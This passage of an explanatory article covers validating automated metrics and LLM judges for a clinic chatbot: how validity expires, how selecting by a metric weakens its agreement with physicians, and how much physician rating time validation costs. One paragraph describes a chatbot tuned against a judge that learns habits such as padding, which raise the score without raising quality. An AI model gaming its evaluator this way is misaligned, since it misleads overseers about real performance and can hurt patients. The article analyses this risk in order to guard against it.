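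The program also prints a warning when a recommended metric's correlation isn't significant. Ryan and colleagues advise asking a domain expert to remove implausible metrics. The warning offers limited protection if the program calculates significance on the same examples it used to choose the metric. The clinic would still need new physician ratings to test the final combination.

### Why validation expires

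Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model performed worse when another model ran them, so they recommend rebuilding the metrics for each new model. Performance can also drop on new tasks. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jin and colleagues in which an essay-scoring program's weighted kappa was 0.225 lower when it had to work across writing prompts than when it was built for a specific one.

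Using a metric to select outputs also weakens its agreement with experts on those outputs. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with physicians' ratings, both are normally distributed, and the clinic's chatbot sends only replies that the judge scores in the top tenth. Those replies average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale but only 0.88 on the physicians'. Among them, the correlation between judge and physicians falls to 0.23, because the selection removes most of the variation in the judge's scores.

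Training a chatbot to score higher can do more damage, because it may learn habits, such as padding, that raise the judge's score but not physicians' ratings. Such tuning was probably one reason COMET-22 ranked systems poorly in the 2025 translation competition.

Optimising against a metric can still improve real performance. Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to build a metric for an airline customer-service agent from 25 practice tasks, and a program then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on that metric. On 25 other tasks, the agent's true success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising directly for true success gave 68%, and the difference between the two results is well within the margin of error. The optimisation was fairly short, at about 2,000 attempts, and the researchers could confirm the improvement because the tasks had a separate, objective check. The clinic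 has no such check for most replies, so it would need physicians to rate the new chatbot's output.

When only the judge changes, the clinic can run the new version on replies that physicians have already rated, as long as nobody has used those replies to tune it. When the chatbot changes, the clinic needs physicians to rate new replies. If the judge's errors still have a standard deviation of 1.5, a random sample of 50 is enough to estimate its average error to within about 0.4 points and so notice a large shift.

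### If experts cost too much

Validating an automated metric takes much less expert time than having experts do the whole evaluation. This addresses the strongest practical objection to validation, which is that developers adopt automated metrics because they can't afford experts. For the clinic, three physicians would each rate 280 random replies and 60 dangerous ones. At three minutes per rating, this takes 51 hours in total. If one physician marked 10,000 replies instead, it would take 500 hours, and the clinic would have to repeat that work for every new chatbot.

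The clinic can reduce the rating time further. If all three physicians rate 100 of the replies and divide the other 240 among themselves, the work falls to 27 hours, and the clinic can still use the shared replies to measure how well the physicians agree. If only one physician is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less expert people and testing whether the judge matches the physician better than the recruits do. The result then depends on how well the recruits rate, and it can't reveal the physician's mistakes.

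The objection is more convincing for an organisation with many different tasks. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out that each new test question needs its own training and validation, a research project that budgets and schedules rarely allow. A clinic with 40 medical topics can't run 40 full studies. It could give most of the physicians' time to topics where a bad reply can injure someone, and use prediction-powered inference to estimate average quality on the rest. On topics no physician has checked, it can still use the judge to choose which replies physicians read first, but it has no basis for presenting the judge's score as a physician's opinion.
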